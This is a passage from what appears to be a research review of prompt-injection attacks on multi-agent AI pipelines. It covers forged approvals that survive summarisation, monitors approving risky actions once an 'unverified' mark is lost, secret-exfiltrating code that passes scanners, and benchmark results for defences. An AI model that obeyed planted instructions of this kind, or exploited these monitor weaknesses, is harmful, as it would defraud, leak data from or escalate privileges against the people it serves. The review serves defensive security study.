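| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 88.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 51.5 |

Hu calls the rise in the last column the status-loss effect. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, approved 9% of the risky actions with the mark and 98% without it, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 5% to 60%. Once the mark was gone, most monitors treated an unverified claim almost exactly like a verified one.

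A small effect from losing the "unverified" mark isn't a good sign, because a monitor may already approve most actions with the mark in place. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions with no claim and 99% with a claim marked unverified, so losing the mark could hardly raise its approval rate. Mistral-7B approved nearly everything from the start. Only five of the eleven monitors (the two largest Qwen models, Llama and the two hosted models) clearly responded to the mark.

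The notes without the mark also lacked the attribution to the planning agent, so the effect isn't due to one word either. Hu tested other wordings on three monitors, and an explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three. Attributing the claim to the requester left approval at 19% on Llama but 87% on Qwen2.5-14B, so naming the source is a poor substitute for stating that nobody has checked the claim.

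The mark did not help every monitor tell good requests from bad ones. On Llama, it also cut approval of safe actions from 70% to 40%. In terms of the bound, much of its effect was to reduce missed detections by raising false alarms.

Hu repeated the test on two sets of requests written by other researchers. An unsupported claim of authorisation raised average approval from 15.6% to 29.8% on 754 harmful prompts from WildGuard, and from 53.0% to 73.5% on 250 unsafe agent actions from ATBench. The notes always attributed the claim to a supervisor. Removing only the mark that the claim was unverified accounted for about 7 points of the WildGuard rise and 11 points of the ATBench rise, much less than the largest effects in the main test. The requests were also more plainly harmful than those in the main test, which gave monitors another reason to refuse.

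#### Losses in summaries and memory

To find out how often ordinary processing loses the unverified status, Hu had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judge 60 summaries and 250 memory notes. The summaries lost the status outright in 10% to 13% of cases, mostly when the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote them. Memory notes lost it far more often, in 36% of Mistral-7B's notes and 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Llama didn't lose it in any of its 12 summaries, so a model that summarises faithfully may still drop the status when writing a short note.

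Hu then connected the parts into a pipeline in which Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the message, Qwen2.5-7B compressed it for memory, and a third model, the monitor, decided whether to approve the action. Approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 81% with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, from 4% to 67% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0% to 57% with Qwen2.5-14B. Rejection of safe actions fell to zero on all three, from 57%, 47% and 100% respectively. Qwen2.5-14B's initial 0% approval of risky actions didn't reflect good judgement, because it rejected every action while the warning was intact.

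These end-to-end figures reflect more than the lost warning, because the chain also made the notes shorter and more assertive. The starting points aren't comparable either, since Qwen2.5-7B approved about half of the marked actions in the main test but only 4% at the start of this one. When Hu replaced the summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, the wording of the warning survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two Qwen monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The better summaries tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the authorisation.

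Hu instructed six of the open models, acting as monitors, to accept only authorisation marked as verified and to refuse or escalate everything else. This eliminated the status-loss effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also made Llama much less willing to approve safe actions, even when their authorisation was marked as verified.

A labelled data field didn't reliably preserve the status when a model rewrote the message. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in at least 85% of messages with such a field but in at most 25% of messages in ordinary prose, while Llama preserved it in 10% with the field and 100% in prose. Hu concludes that software should carry the status separately from the text and attach it to the particular claim. That seems right, but Hu didn't build or test such a system.

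The rates may not apply to the strongest current systems, because all nine open monitors in the main test have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o-mini is also old and small. Newer models aren't automatically safe, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash is recent and showed the largest effect. One person wrote the 40 risky actions to be borderline, and Hu deliberately left out obviously harmful ones. The actions cover payments, data exports and access rights, but the study doesn't report separate results for each, so it can't show which payload a lost warning helps most.

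#### Forged approvals in newer agents

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, October 2026), a study for the security company Pixee, examined nine coding agents and found a related failure with much newer models. When a coding agent's context fills up, the surrounding software has a model summarise the conversation and then discards the original. Five of the nine agents first turn the conversation into plain text, which lets planted text pass for something the user wrote. In those five, a forged approval appeared in the summary as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs, with 15 runs per agent. This never happened in the other four, which store the author of each message separately from its text.

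After that, nothing in the summary distinguished the forged approval from a real one. A fresh agent working from a short session's summary ran the attacker's harmless test command in 5 of 5 runs with each kind of approval. With a long session's summary, it did so in 2 of 5 runs with each kind, and it never did so without an approval. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the rates are equal, but the results are consistent with a distance near zero.

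Software that still has the user's real messages can detect forgeries much better. Dabirsiaghi compared each claim in the summary with those messages at five levels of strictness. The best setting caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 2% of legitimate content. The distance for this wider view must therefore be roughly 0.75 or more, by the bound.

In live tests, agents never carried out a command to steal credentials, even when they accepted the forged approval as genuine, though Dabirsiaghi doesn't say how many times this was tried. The result still suggests that agents may refuse some payloads because of what they do, while a quiet change to a list of approvers gives them no such reason to refuse.

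### RELAY-1: verifiers that saw the problem

Verifiers can also fail when they can see the evidence. Sidot tested this in RELAY-1, where five agents sort a request, write code for it, scan the code, review it and deploy it. The agents ran on five models from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, mostly older ones, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scanner. An outside request asked for a reporting feature whose code would send the system's secrets to the attacker. One version of the request also falsely claimed prior security approval. Deployment was simulated, and a run counted as compromised if the pipeline deployed code that would send the secrets.

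A content detector that looks for dangerous code flagged none of the 40 runs with the false approval and the scanner in place, because the code was ordinary and contained none of the patterns that such a detector recognises. The scanner, which could reason about what the code was for, blocked about 20%. In many of the runs it let through, the agents' notes cited the invented approval as a reason to proceed. The scanner had the relevant evidence but discounted it. The bound limits what the best possible verifier can do with a given view, and a real verifier may do far worse.

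Removing the scanner still made the pipeline much more likely to deploy the harmful code. With the scanner in place, it did so in 4 of the 40 runs that included the false approval. Without the scanner, the rate ranged from 35% to 55% depending on the conditions, with a maximum of 11 of 20 runs. The scanner's blocking rate can't explain this difference, since blocking a fifth of the attacks would only have lowered those rates to between 28% and 44%. Sidot points out that the developer agent sometimes removed the secrets from the code after the scanner had flagged it. But that only applies to flagged code, so part of the scanner's benefit remains unexplained.

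Sidot also tested whether verifiers block fewer attacks when told that others will check. In the version without the false approval, each verifier was told either that it was the only security control or that it was one of several. The scanner blocked 41% of attacks in the first case (24 of 59) and 30% in the second (18 of 60). A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), so it is weak evidence of any effect. The reviewer and the approver blocked attacks less often than the scanner and showed smaller differences in the same direction.

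Asking the scanner to explain its assessment raised its blocking rate from 20% to 44% when it believed it was alone, but made no difference when it believed it was in a chain. This may be useful when designing a verifier, but it also means that researchers can change the result by asking for explanations.

Sidot works for Senthex, the security vendor whose firewall supplied the content detector. Sidot recommends a control that tracks whether a request came from outside, but RELAY-1 didn't test that control. The study used one scenario and one assignment of models to roles. It included no harmless requests, so the detector's false-alarm rate is unknown. The detector blocked 41% of attacks, but it could block just as large a share of harmless requests. RELAY-1 is also not a matched comparison with ATLAS-1, the fraud study before it, because the business setting and the delivery changed along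 with the payload.

### Why adding verifiers helps less than expected

If one verifier misses an attack, a second may catch it, but only if the two tend to miss different attacks. Suppose each misses a share m of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

If each verifier misses m = 30% of attacks and their misses are independent, 9% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice as many. If they always fail together, it stays at 30%, and the second verifier catches no additional attacks.

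Letting either verifier block a payment also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of clean invoices, two independent verifiers together flag 9.75%. Correlated verifiers add fewer false alarms, but only because the second one more often repeats the first one's decision.

Correlations of this size are realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models got the same 51 questions wrong, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

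Kohli converts the average correlation φ into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel.

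Some of these errors may come from questions on which people disagree, and nobody was trying to fool the models, so 0.39 isn't an estimate for verifiers under attack. The figure under attack could well be higher, because an attacker who knows roughly which models a company uses can look for text that gets past all of them. Using different providers doesn't guarantee independence either, as Kohli's nine models came from seven providers.

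Verifiers that have the same view also share one detection bound, however they combine their votes. A hundred verifiers that see only the draft payment can't detect that the intake agent has emailed out the supplier list. Letting one verifier read the outgoing mail would help more than adding verifiers.

*JuryProbe* (2026) applies this approach to panels of models that judge factual claims. The judges can miss the same false statements, so their agreement isn't always good evidence, and the system checks risky approvals against outside sources. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also looks for a signal from a different kind of evidence, and argues that average measures such as n_eff can overlook the signal's value when it is concentrated in a few cases. For example, checking invoices against an independent supplier register might change the decision on three of them a year. That would hardly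 show up in an average over thousands, but those three could be the ones that pay an attacker.

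## What each payload does to downstream agents

The three payloads in the invoice example take effect at different points in the pipeline, which determines what later agents can do about them. They can catch a false account number until the payment agent acts, but they can at best report a theft that has already happened. A new permission changes the conditions they work under.

### A toy model of timing

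A small calculation shows how much this matters. Its probabilities are invented for illustration.

Suppose a false account number has to get past n agents, and each passes it on with probability p. Suppose also that an instruction to steal data reaches n agents, each of which has the data and a way to send it, and that each obeys with probability q. If the agents decide independently,

P(fraud) = pⁿ

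P(exfiltration) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If fraud succeeds only when all four agents pass on the false number, and each does so with probability p = 0.6, it succeeds 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. Exfiltration succeeds if any one of four exposed agents obeys the theft instruction, which at q = 0.2 happens 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% of the time. Exfiltration is therefore more than four times as likely to succeed, even though each agent is only a third as likely to obey the theft instruction as to pass on the false number.

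Doubling the number of agents to eight lowers the fraud figure to 1.7% and raises the exfiltration figure to 83%. But an extra agent increases the risk of theft only if it can both read the data and send it out. In the invoice pipeline, only the intake agent can leak the mailbox by itself, so n = 1 and the theft succeeds 20% of the time.

Theft can also need a chain of agents, as in *OMNI-LEAK*. Its chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step, as it is for fraud. Naik and colleagues also added a report-writing agent and a calendar agent that the attack didn't need. When the attacker didn't know the database's layout, leaks on GPT-4.1-mini stayed about as common, going from one in every 7 to 13 queries to one in every 6 to 12. On Gemini 2.5 Flash they became rarer, going from one in every 14 to 20 queries to one in every 33 to 46. The number of agents is therefore a poor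 way to estimate the risk of theft.

Suppose an attacker first escalates privileges by using planted text to get an outsider onto the list of approvers, and this raises each agent's chance of passing a false account number from 0.6 to 0.9. Fraud then gets past all four agents about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the new permission takes effect only after two of them have done their checks, fraud succeeds about 29% of the time (0.6² × 0.9²).

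If the escalation works with probability e, and the attacker gives up when it fails, the two-step attack succeeds with probability 0.66e. This beats the direct fraud when e is above about 0.2. Once granted, the permission lasts, so over five later invoices the attacker can expect 3.3 successful frauds instead of 0.65, provided nobody notices the earlier ones.

A later privilege escalation can make a failed attack succeed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a worm whose instructions kept spreading between agents after a filter had blocked its harmful command, so the copies could do damage if an agent's permissions later changed.

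### When agents' decisions are related

The formulas assume that each agent's decision is independent of the others. A simple way to relax this is to suppose that all four agents share a single outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise decide independently. The correlation between any two agents is then also ρ, and

P(fraud) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p⁴

P(exfiltration) = ρq + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − q)⁴].

| Correlation ρ | Fraud succeeds | Exfiltration succeeds |
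|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 59% |
| 0.39 | 31% | 44% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% |

Correlation makes fraud more likely to succeed, because when one agent misses the false number, the others are more likely to miss it too. It makes theft less likely to succeed, because a thief gains most when the agents have different weaknesses. Above ρ ≈ 0.54, fraud is more likely to succeed than theft. The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli measured between language models' errors, but that task had no attacker, so the 13% and 59% are best read as one end of a range.

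An attacker can also create the correlation on purpose. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes planted text that makes one agent take a harmful action and makes a second agent, meant to check the first independently, vouch for it.

Later agents may also be more likely than earlier ones to pass on the false number, for instance when a summary drops the warning that nobody has verified it. If the four agents pass it on with probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the fraud succeeds about 30% of the time.

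An agent may also never read the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested a single agent on 20 scenarios, varying the text's position from the first to the fifth tool result. Between the first and third positions, each extra step cut the attack's odds of success to about a third of what they had been, mainly because many tasks ended before the agent reached the text. Studies should count such runs separately from those in which the agent read the text and resisted it.

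### Success rates by payload

Of the four studies of multi-agent systems that bear on these differences, only *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) report results by payload. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* compare attacks by where or how they enter the system.

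ACIArena has 1,356 test cases, each pairing one of 28 attacks with an ordinary problem in maths, programming, science or medicine. It covers six multi-agent systems:

- MetaGPT passes work along a chain of five software roles.
- AutoGen is a conversation between two agents.
- CAMEL adds a critic and a task specifier to such a conversation.
- AgentVerse has a solver, a critic, an evaluator and an agent that assigns roles.
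- Self Consistency merges five separate answers.
- LLM Debate merges the views of three debaters.

One agent is hostile or compromised in each run. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its role description or the messages between agents, and they have three objectives. Hijacking makes the system do something other than its task, such as writing code that contacts an attacker's server. Disruption stops it from completing the task. Exfiltration makes it reveal a secret such as an access key.

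The table gives success rates on GPT-4o-mini, in per cent, in the order hijacking / disruption / exfiltration.

| System | Maths | Programming | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 7 / 37 / 23 | 20 / 59 / 26 | 1 / 29 / 1 | 0 / 31 / 11 |
| AutoGen | 19 / 53 / 48 | 81 / 91 / 78 | 50 / 43 / 23 | 47 / 49 / 30 |
| AgentVerse | 27 / 55 / 41 | 48 / 46 / 80 | 25 / 11 / 11 | 23 / 18 / 19 |
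| MetaGPT | not tested | 100 / 89 / 80 | not tested | not tested |
| Self Consistency | 28 / 75 / 44 | 95 / 77 / 80 | 17 / 16 / 41 | 15 / 16 / 38 |
| LLM Debate | 17 / 65 / 57 | 100 / 87 / 80 | 25 / 22 / 12 | 25 / 23 / 17 |

The objectives have no fixed order of difficulty. Disruption has the highest success rate in 10 of the 21 combinations of system and subject, hijacking in 8 and exfiltration in 3. Exfiltration succeeds more often than hijacking in 10 combinations and less often in 11. The subject matters at least as much as the objective. For example, exfiltration from AgentVerse works 80% of the time in programming and 11% in science. An and colleagues suggest that code is vulnerable because a planted instruction can end up in executable code and is hard to spot in a long program.

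CAMEL's rates may be low because it was not capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions, so they are not a sign of good security. Even without an attack, it solved only 41% of the maths problems, 14% of the programming problems and 7% of the medical ones.

The table can't be used to test the toy model's main contrast, because An and colleagues judged every attack by the system's final response. In one exfiltration attack, planted text tells agents to put the user's access key in a comment inside the code they write. The attack succeeds only if the key reaches the final answer, as a false account number would have to. If an agent emailed the key out partway through, the attack would not count as a success. Neither fraud injection nor granting a permission has its own category.

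How well an entry route worked also depended on the attacker's objective. Tampering with messages between agents could succeed almost every time at disruption but was ineffective for exfiltration. In AutoGen's maths tasks, on all three models tested, the most dangerous agent to compromise was the one standing in for the user when the objective was hijacking, but the assistant when it was disruption or exfiltration. A company that protects only the agent most exposed to one payload may leave the agent most exposed to another unprotected.

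*PEAR* tests a simpler system, in which a planner breaks the user's request into steps and an executor carries them out with tools for banking, Slack, travel or office work. The benchmark has 40 attack tasks for each of three goals: harmful actions (such as setting up a recurring payment to the attacker), privacy leaks and resource exhaustion. The researchers first gave the system these tasks as user requests. The table shows success rates in per cent.

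| Planner and executor | Harmful action | Privacy leak | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 81.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-nano | 82.5 | 77.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 85.0 | 75.5 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.0 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.5 | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Harmful actions succeeded more often than privacy leaks in every pairing, by 5 to 18 percentage points. The exhaustion rates are less informative because a run that timed out or hit its retry limit counted as a successful attack, so a model could fail the test just by being slow.

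Harmful actions still succeeded more often than privacy leaks when the researchers injected the tasks into the system while it worked on an ordinary request. When the injected text was in the planner's initial input, harmful actions succeeded in 82% of runs on the GPT models and 89% on the Gemini models, compared with 73% and 79% for privacy leaks. When it was in the messages to and from the executor, harmful actions succeeded in 61% to 76% of runs on the GPT models, and privacy leaks in 53% to 57%. The researchers left exhaustion out of these tests because injecting text lengthens a run by itself.

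This is close to a fair comparison of payloads, since the models and the entry point stay the same within each pair. But Dong and colleagues wrote a different connecting text for each goal. On the GPT models, the text presented a harmful action as an extra requirement from the user and a privacy leak as a step for data governance. This difference in wording could explain some or all of the 10-point gap.

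Some of the criteria for a successful privacy leak are also loose. One banking task counts a leak if the agent calls the functions that read the customer's data, even if it never sends the data anywhere. A Slack task counts one if the agent sends a colleague a tracking link. The reported leak rates are therefore not exfiltration rates.

Planting text at the planner generally worked better than planting it at the executor, although the planner is one step further from the tools. The executor evidently didn't act as a check, probably because its job is to follow the planner's instructions. If each agent had a fixed chance of stopping the attack, the extra step should have lowered the success rate.

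### Defences that made other attacks worse

An and colleagues tested six defences on programming tasks. A small classifier looks for injected instructions. Delimiters mark where untrusted text begins and ends, and the "sandwich" method repeats the user's task after that text. AGrail uses an agent to check for unsafe behaviour, while G-Safeguard removes connections between agents. ACI-Sentinel, which they propose, keeps only the passages of each agent's output that are directly relevant to the user's request. The table shows the results on MetaGPT as percentages.

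| Defence | Tasks solved without attack | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Exfiltration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 79 | 80 | 60 |
| Classifier | 26 | 91 | 87 | 61 |
| Delimiters | 19 | 67 | 82 | 60 |
| Sandwich | 51 | 10 | 0 | 72 |
| AGrail | 7 | 12 | 97 | 20 |
| G-Safeguard | 31 | 46 | 93 | 43 |
| ACI-Sentinel | 44 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

(The undefended rates differ from those in the earlier table, so the rows here are comparable only with one another.)

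The sandwich method almost eliminated hijacking and disruption but raised exfiltration from 60% to 72%, so testing it only on the first two would have made it look like an excellent defence. An and colleagues think exfiltration rose because their attacks present the leak as part of the user's task, so repeating the task reinforces the instruction to leak, but they didn't test this explanation. The effect varied by system, with exfiltration rising from 54% to 60% on AutoGen but falling from 62% to 58% on AgentVerse.

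AGrail sharply reduced both hijacking and exfiltration, but with it MetaGPT could solve only 7% of its tasks even without an attack. This low success rate may also explain part of the 97% disruption rate, since a system that already fails most of its tasks is easily counted as disrupted. G-Safeguard had a similar but smaller problem. Its design assumes agents with identical roles that settle questions by majority vote, but MetaGPT's agents have different roles and build on one another's work.

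ACI-Sentinel did best overall, though it raised disruption on AgentVerse from 60% to 74%. When the researchers redesigned the hijacking attacks to get past it, their success rate rose from 7% to 37% on AutoGen, from 3% to 13% on AgentVerse and from 0% to 10% on MetaGPT.

### Measures of spread and recovery

A success rate doesn't show where in the pipeline an attack gained or lost ground. Sharma and colleagues propose a formula for the chance that a given agent j becomes compromised. Let cᵢ be 1 if agent i is compromised and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢⱼ be the chance that j fails to neutralise malicious input from i. Then

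P(j compromised) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − cᵢpᵢⱼ),

where the product runs over all the agents that j trusts. With two compromised agents upstream and a 30% chance for each, j becomes compromised 51% of the time. This again assumes independence. The length of the longest path and the total number of compromised agents, which they call the blast radius, then describe how far the attack got.

These measures suit an attack that spreads like a worm but not data theft, because Sharma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it compromises at least one agent beyond the first. If an intake agent emailed out the whole mailbox by itself, the attack would have a blast radius of one and would not count as successful. The number of compromised agents matters more for repair, since each copy of a planted instruction is another place to clean up, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out.

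ACIArena has a measure of its own, the propagation vulnerability index (PVI). The researchers make each agent hostile in turn and record the success rate ASRᵢ and the shortest distance Lᵢ from that agent to the final response. The index is a weighted average that gives distant agents more weight:

PVI = Σᵢ (Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ) · ASRᵢ.

If three agents at distances 1, 2 and 3 have attack success rates of 60%, 50% and 20%, the index is (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2) / 6 ≈ 0.37, compared with an unweighted average of 0.43. The index is lower than the average because attacks from further away succeeded less often. This can't be inferred from the index alone, which would also be 0.37 if attacks succeeded 37% of the time at every distance. Dividing the index by the unweighted average would separate how well attacks spread from how vulnerable the system is overall. For data theft, the relevant distance is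 to the nearest sink, not to the final response.

An and colleagues use the index to argue that a critic agent can improve security but may also spread malicious text if it exchanges many messages with other agents. CAMEL's critic, which communicates in one direction, did better on the index than AgentVerse's. This comparison covers only two systems, and CAMEL's general failure to complete tasks may again be part of the reason.

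It also helps to know how often later agents correct a false value. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows individual false claims through chains of two or three agents and records whether each agent corrects, weakens, preserves or amplifies them. Its recovery rate measures how often the claims are corrected. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts a group as having reached false consensus only if belief in the claim stays above a threshold for several rounds, which excludes a mistake that the next agent fixes. Both studies concern ordinary errors, but the measures would work equally well for a planted account number. Neither measure has an equivalent for data theft, because later agents can't take back data that has already been emailed out.

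*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) uses a unique marker to track whether agents read planted text, save it, relay it and act on it. Every model read the text in every run, so the models differed in safety only in what they did next. Claude, for example, removed the injected text when it summarised material for memory. The method can show whether an agent dropped a payload or passed it to a later agent that refused it.

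Attacks with similar success rates can also differ in how much damage they do. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) reports a severity measure alongside each success rate. The measure depends on the attack's goal: how much of the surrounding system a hijacked agent affects, how large the error in a falsified result is, or how many times more resources a draining attack uses than normal work.

### Entry point, pipeline structure and model

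*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports attacks on a six-agent pipeline for analysing financial documents. The success rate was 31% for injections in messages between agents, 28% for attacks that spread by manipulating the orchestrator's routing, merging of results or stopping rule, and 43% for text in tool outputs. An attempt counted as a success if an agent acted outside its permitted scope, whether by leaking data, gaining permissions or corrupting a result. The study doesn't separate these outcomes, so each rate covers a mixture of payloads.

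These averages are also on the high side. The researchers tried 50 texts for each of 14 attack methods on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest of the three models' rates for each method. Every model may therefore have been less vulnerable than the averages suggest.

Bappy and colleagues built a larger pipeline with ten agents: an orchestrator, a planner, four agents that do the work, two that review it, and two that write and check the final answer. They ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and attacked it in four ways. A hop is one handover from an agent to the next.

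| Attack | Test of success | Success rate | Hops travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a retrieved page | text travels at least two hops without a flag | 61–72% | 4–6 |
| False plans or review verdicts | orchestrator accepts them without verification | 79–83% | 4–6 |
| False signal that the task is finished | pipeline's compliance with its plan falls below 0.5 | 81–86% | under 2 |
| Impostor in an agent's place | later agents accept and forward its output | 76–78% | not stated |

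The paper calls the first attack the most effective, which fits its damage better than its success rate. It reduced the accuracy of the final answers the most but had the lowest success rate of the four. Ranking the success rates would mean little, though, because each attack has its own test for success. The paper also reports 20 tasks, but its counts of 1,080 attacks and 90 clean runs match 30.

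The pipeline rarely recovered. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against an impostor agent, and all three models stayed below 10% against instructions in a retrieved page or a false completion signal. Four agents came between the working agents and the final output, but these later checks gave little protection.

A false completion signal ends the process before later agents can act. In the toy model, cutting the number of checks from four to one raises the fraud's success rate from 13% to 60%. The signal's low hop count therefore doesn't mean it is safe. Agents also stop early without an attacker. Bappy and colleagues found that in 56 of 147 recorded runs of ordinary agent systems, the agent had stopped before completing its plan.

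They conclude that vulnerability depends on the pipeline's structure and hardly at all on the model, because success rates differed by at most 7 points between models but by 25 points between attacks. The ranges they report don't support this. The rates for instructions in a retrieved page span 11 points across the three models, and for a model at the top of that range, the rate for the false completion signal is at most 14 points higher.

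The researchers ran all four attacks on the same pipeline and used a different test of success for each, so differences between the results can't show the effect of the pipeline's structure. Their formula for success has no term for the model, but this is an assumption, not a finding.

The model swaps in *OMNI-LEAK* showed that the choice of model affects whether an attack works, but the structure of the system matters too. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks that worked 37% to 77% of the time on single agents. Neither ever worked on three multi-agent systems, but an attack adapted to those systems' structure worked 40% to 78% of the time. The attacks may have had a harder goal in the multi-agent tests, where they had to cause actions such as deleting a file rather than just a click on a pop-up. An and colleagues found that the agents' roles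 matter as well as their connections, since changing only the roles could make an almost perfect attack largely ineffective.

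## Which defences act on which payload

The payload matters most for prompt-injection defences that check the action an agent is about to take, whatever text led to it. These defences are information-flow rules, permission rules and audits. They need a rule about which actions are wrong, and no simple rule covers all three of a payment to the wrong account, an email containing the supplier list and a new name on the list of approvers. The payload matters less for prompts, filters and training, which are meant to keep the model from following any planted text.

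### The INFUSE benchmark

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences of both sorts on the same group of attacks. The agent carries out 40 software tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying programs. Its only tool is a command line in an isolated container, where it runs one command per turn. The researchers wrote 56 attacks in five categories and planted them in files, file names, settings, archives and program output that the agent reads.

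| Category | Attacks | Example | In the defence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 11 | send contributors' names and emails to an outside address | no |
| Unauthorised data manipulation | 13 | lower the version number of a package | yes |
| Privilege escalation | 12 | change a service account from viewer to administrator | yes |
| System corruption or safety bypass | 10 | switch off the checks that run before code is saved | yes |
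| Supply chain | 10 | fix a library at a version with a known flaw | yes |

Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of undefended runs according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential. By the judge's count, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most vulnerable at 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending cap cut its runs short. The next lowest were GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 8.4%.

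A more capable model wasn't always safer. GPT-5 followed the planted text in 26.3% of runs, three times as often as GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often mistook the attacker's instruction for a required step of the task, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. No model refused in more than 1% of runs.

The software around the model also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the agent running in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and only 22.4% worked again. Some of the drop would probably have occurred in the original software too, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had succeeded.

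The researchers tested the defences against 20 attacks, numbered 101 to 120, mostly on tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. None of the 20 steals data, so the results are evidence about altered records, permission changes, disabled safeguards and poisoned software, but not about exfiltration. The researchers also report each defence's effect by model and not by attack category, so the results don't show whether a defence stopped permission changes but not altered records, or the reverse.

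| Defence | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened prompt | 58.2 | 14.3 |
| Marked boundaries | 58.2 | 25.7 |
| Rewriting outside text | 58.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen Guard | 58.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.2 | 44.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign, 8B | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70B | 29.6 | 7.8 |
| CaMeL-style control | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Adapted Progent | 33.7 | 39.8 |

(The last two rows are averages over five models.)

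The starting rates differ because the table combines three experiments with different models and tasks. Relative to those starting rates, the hardened prompt cut attack success by 75% and the larger Meta-SecAlign model cut it by 74%, although the prompt's reduction was twice as large in percentage points. Even the first five rows aren't fully matched, because on four of the five models the researchers tried the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks.

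### Hardened prompts and marked boundaries

The hardened prompt puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only what is inside them. It also adds a reminder after everything the agent reads. Marked boundaries wrap each piece of outside text in labels that give its source, and add a warning not to follow instructions inside it. Neither defence inspects anything, and both depend on the model following the prompt, so neither guarantees protection.

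They were still among the most effective measures in INFUSE, and they require few resources. Their effect on ordinary work varied by model. With the hardened prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, presumably because it spent fewer turns on the attacker's instructions, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 16.9 points.

In the invoice pipeline, this defence could stop the payment agent from following a planted instruction to add an approver. It does not help if the invoice only contains a false account number. The company asked the extraction agent to extract account numbers, so the agent copies the false one even when reminded to follow only the company's instructions.

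It is uncertain whether prompt hardening works against data theft. An and colleagues tested a closely related defence, the sandwich method, and found that it made theft more common on MetaGPT, though it nearly eliminated their other two kinds of attack. Prompt hardening could have the same weakness, and INFUSE would not have revealed it because its tests included no exfiltration attacks.

### Input filters

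A filter screens text before it reaches the agent and removes whatever looks like an injection. In INFUSE, two guard models from Meta and Alibaba checked each piece of outside text, and anything they flagged was replaced with a fixed placeholder. About three-quarters of the attacks that worked without a filter still worked with one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these guard models were built for chat safety, and they limit the finding to the format and settings they tested. A guard model trained specifically on injections might do better.

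Another defence used a model to rewrite outside text as neutral facts. With this defence, attacks became slightly more successful on two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. The rewriting instructions also require the model to preserve all numbers exactly, which is sensible for ordinary work but means that a false account number passes through unchanged.

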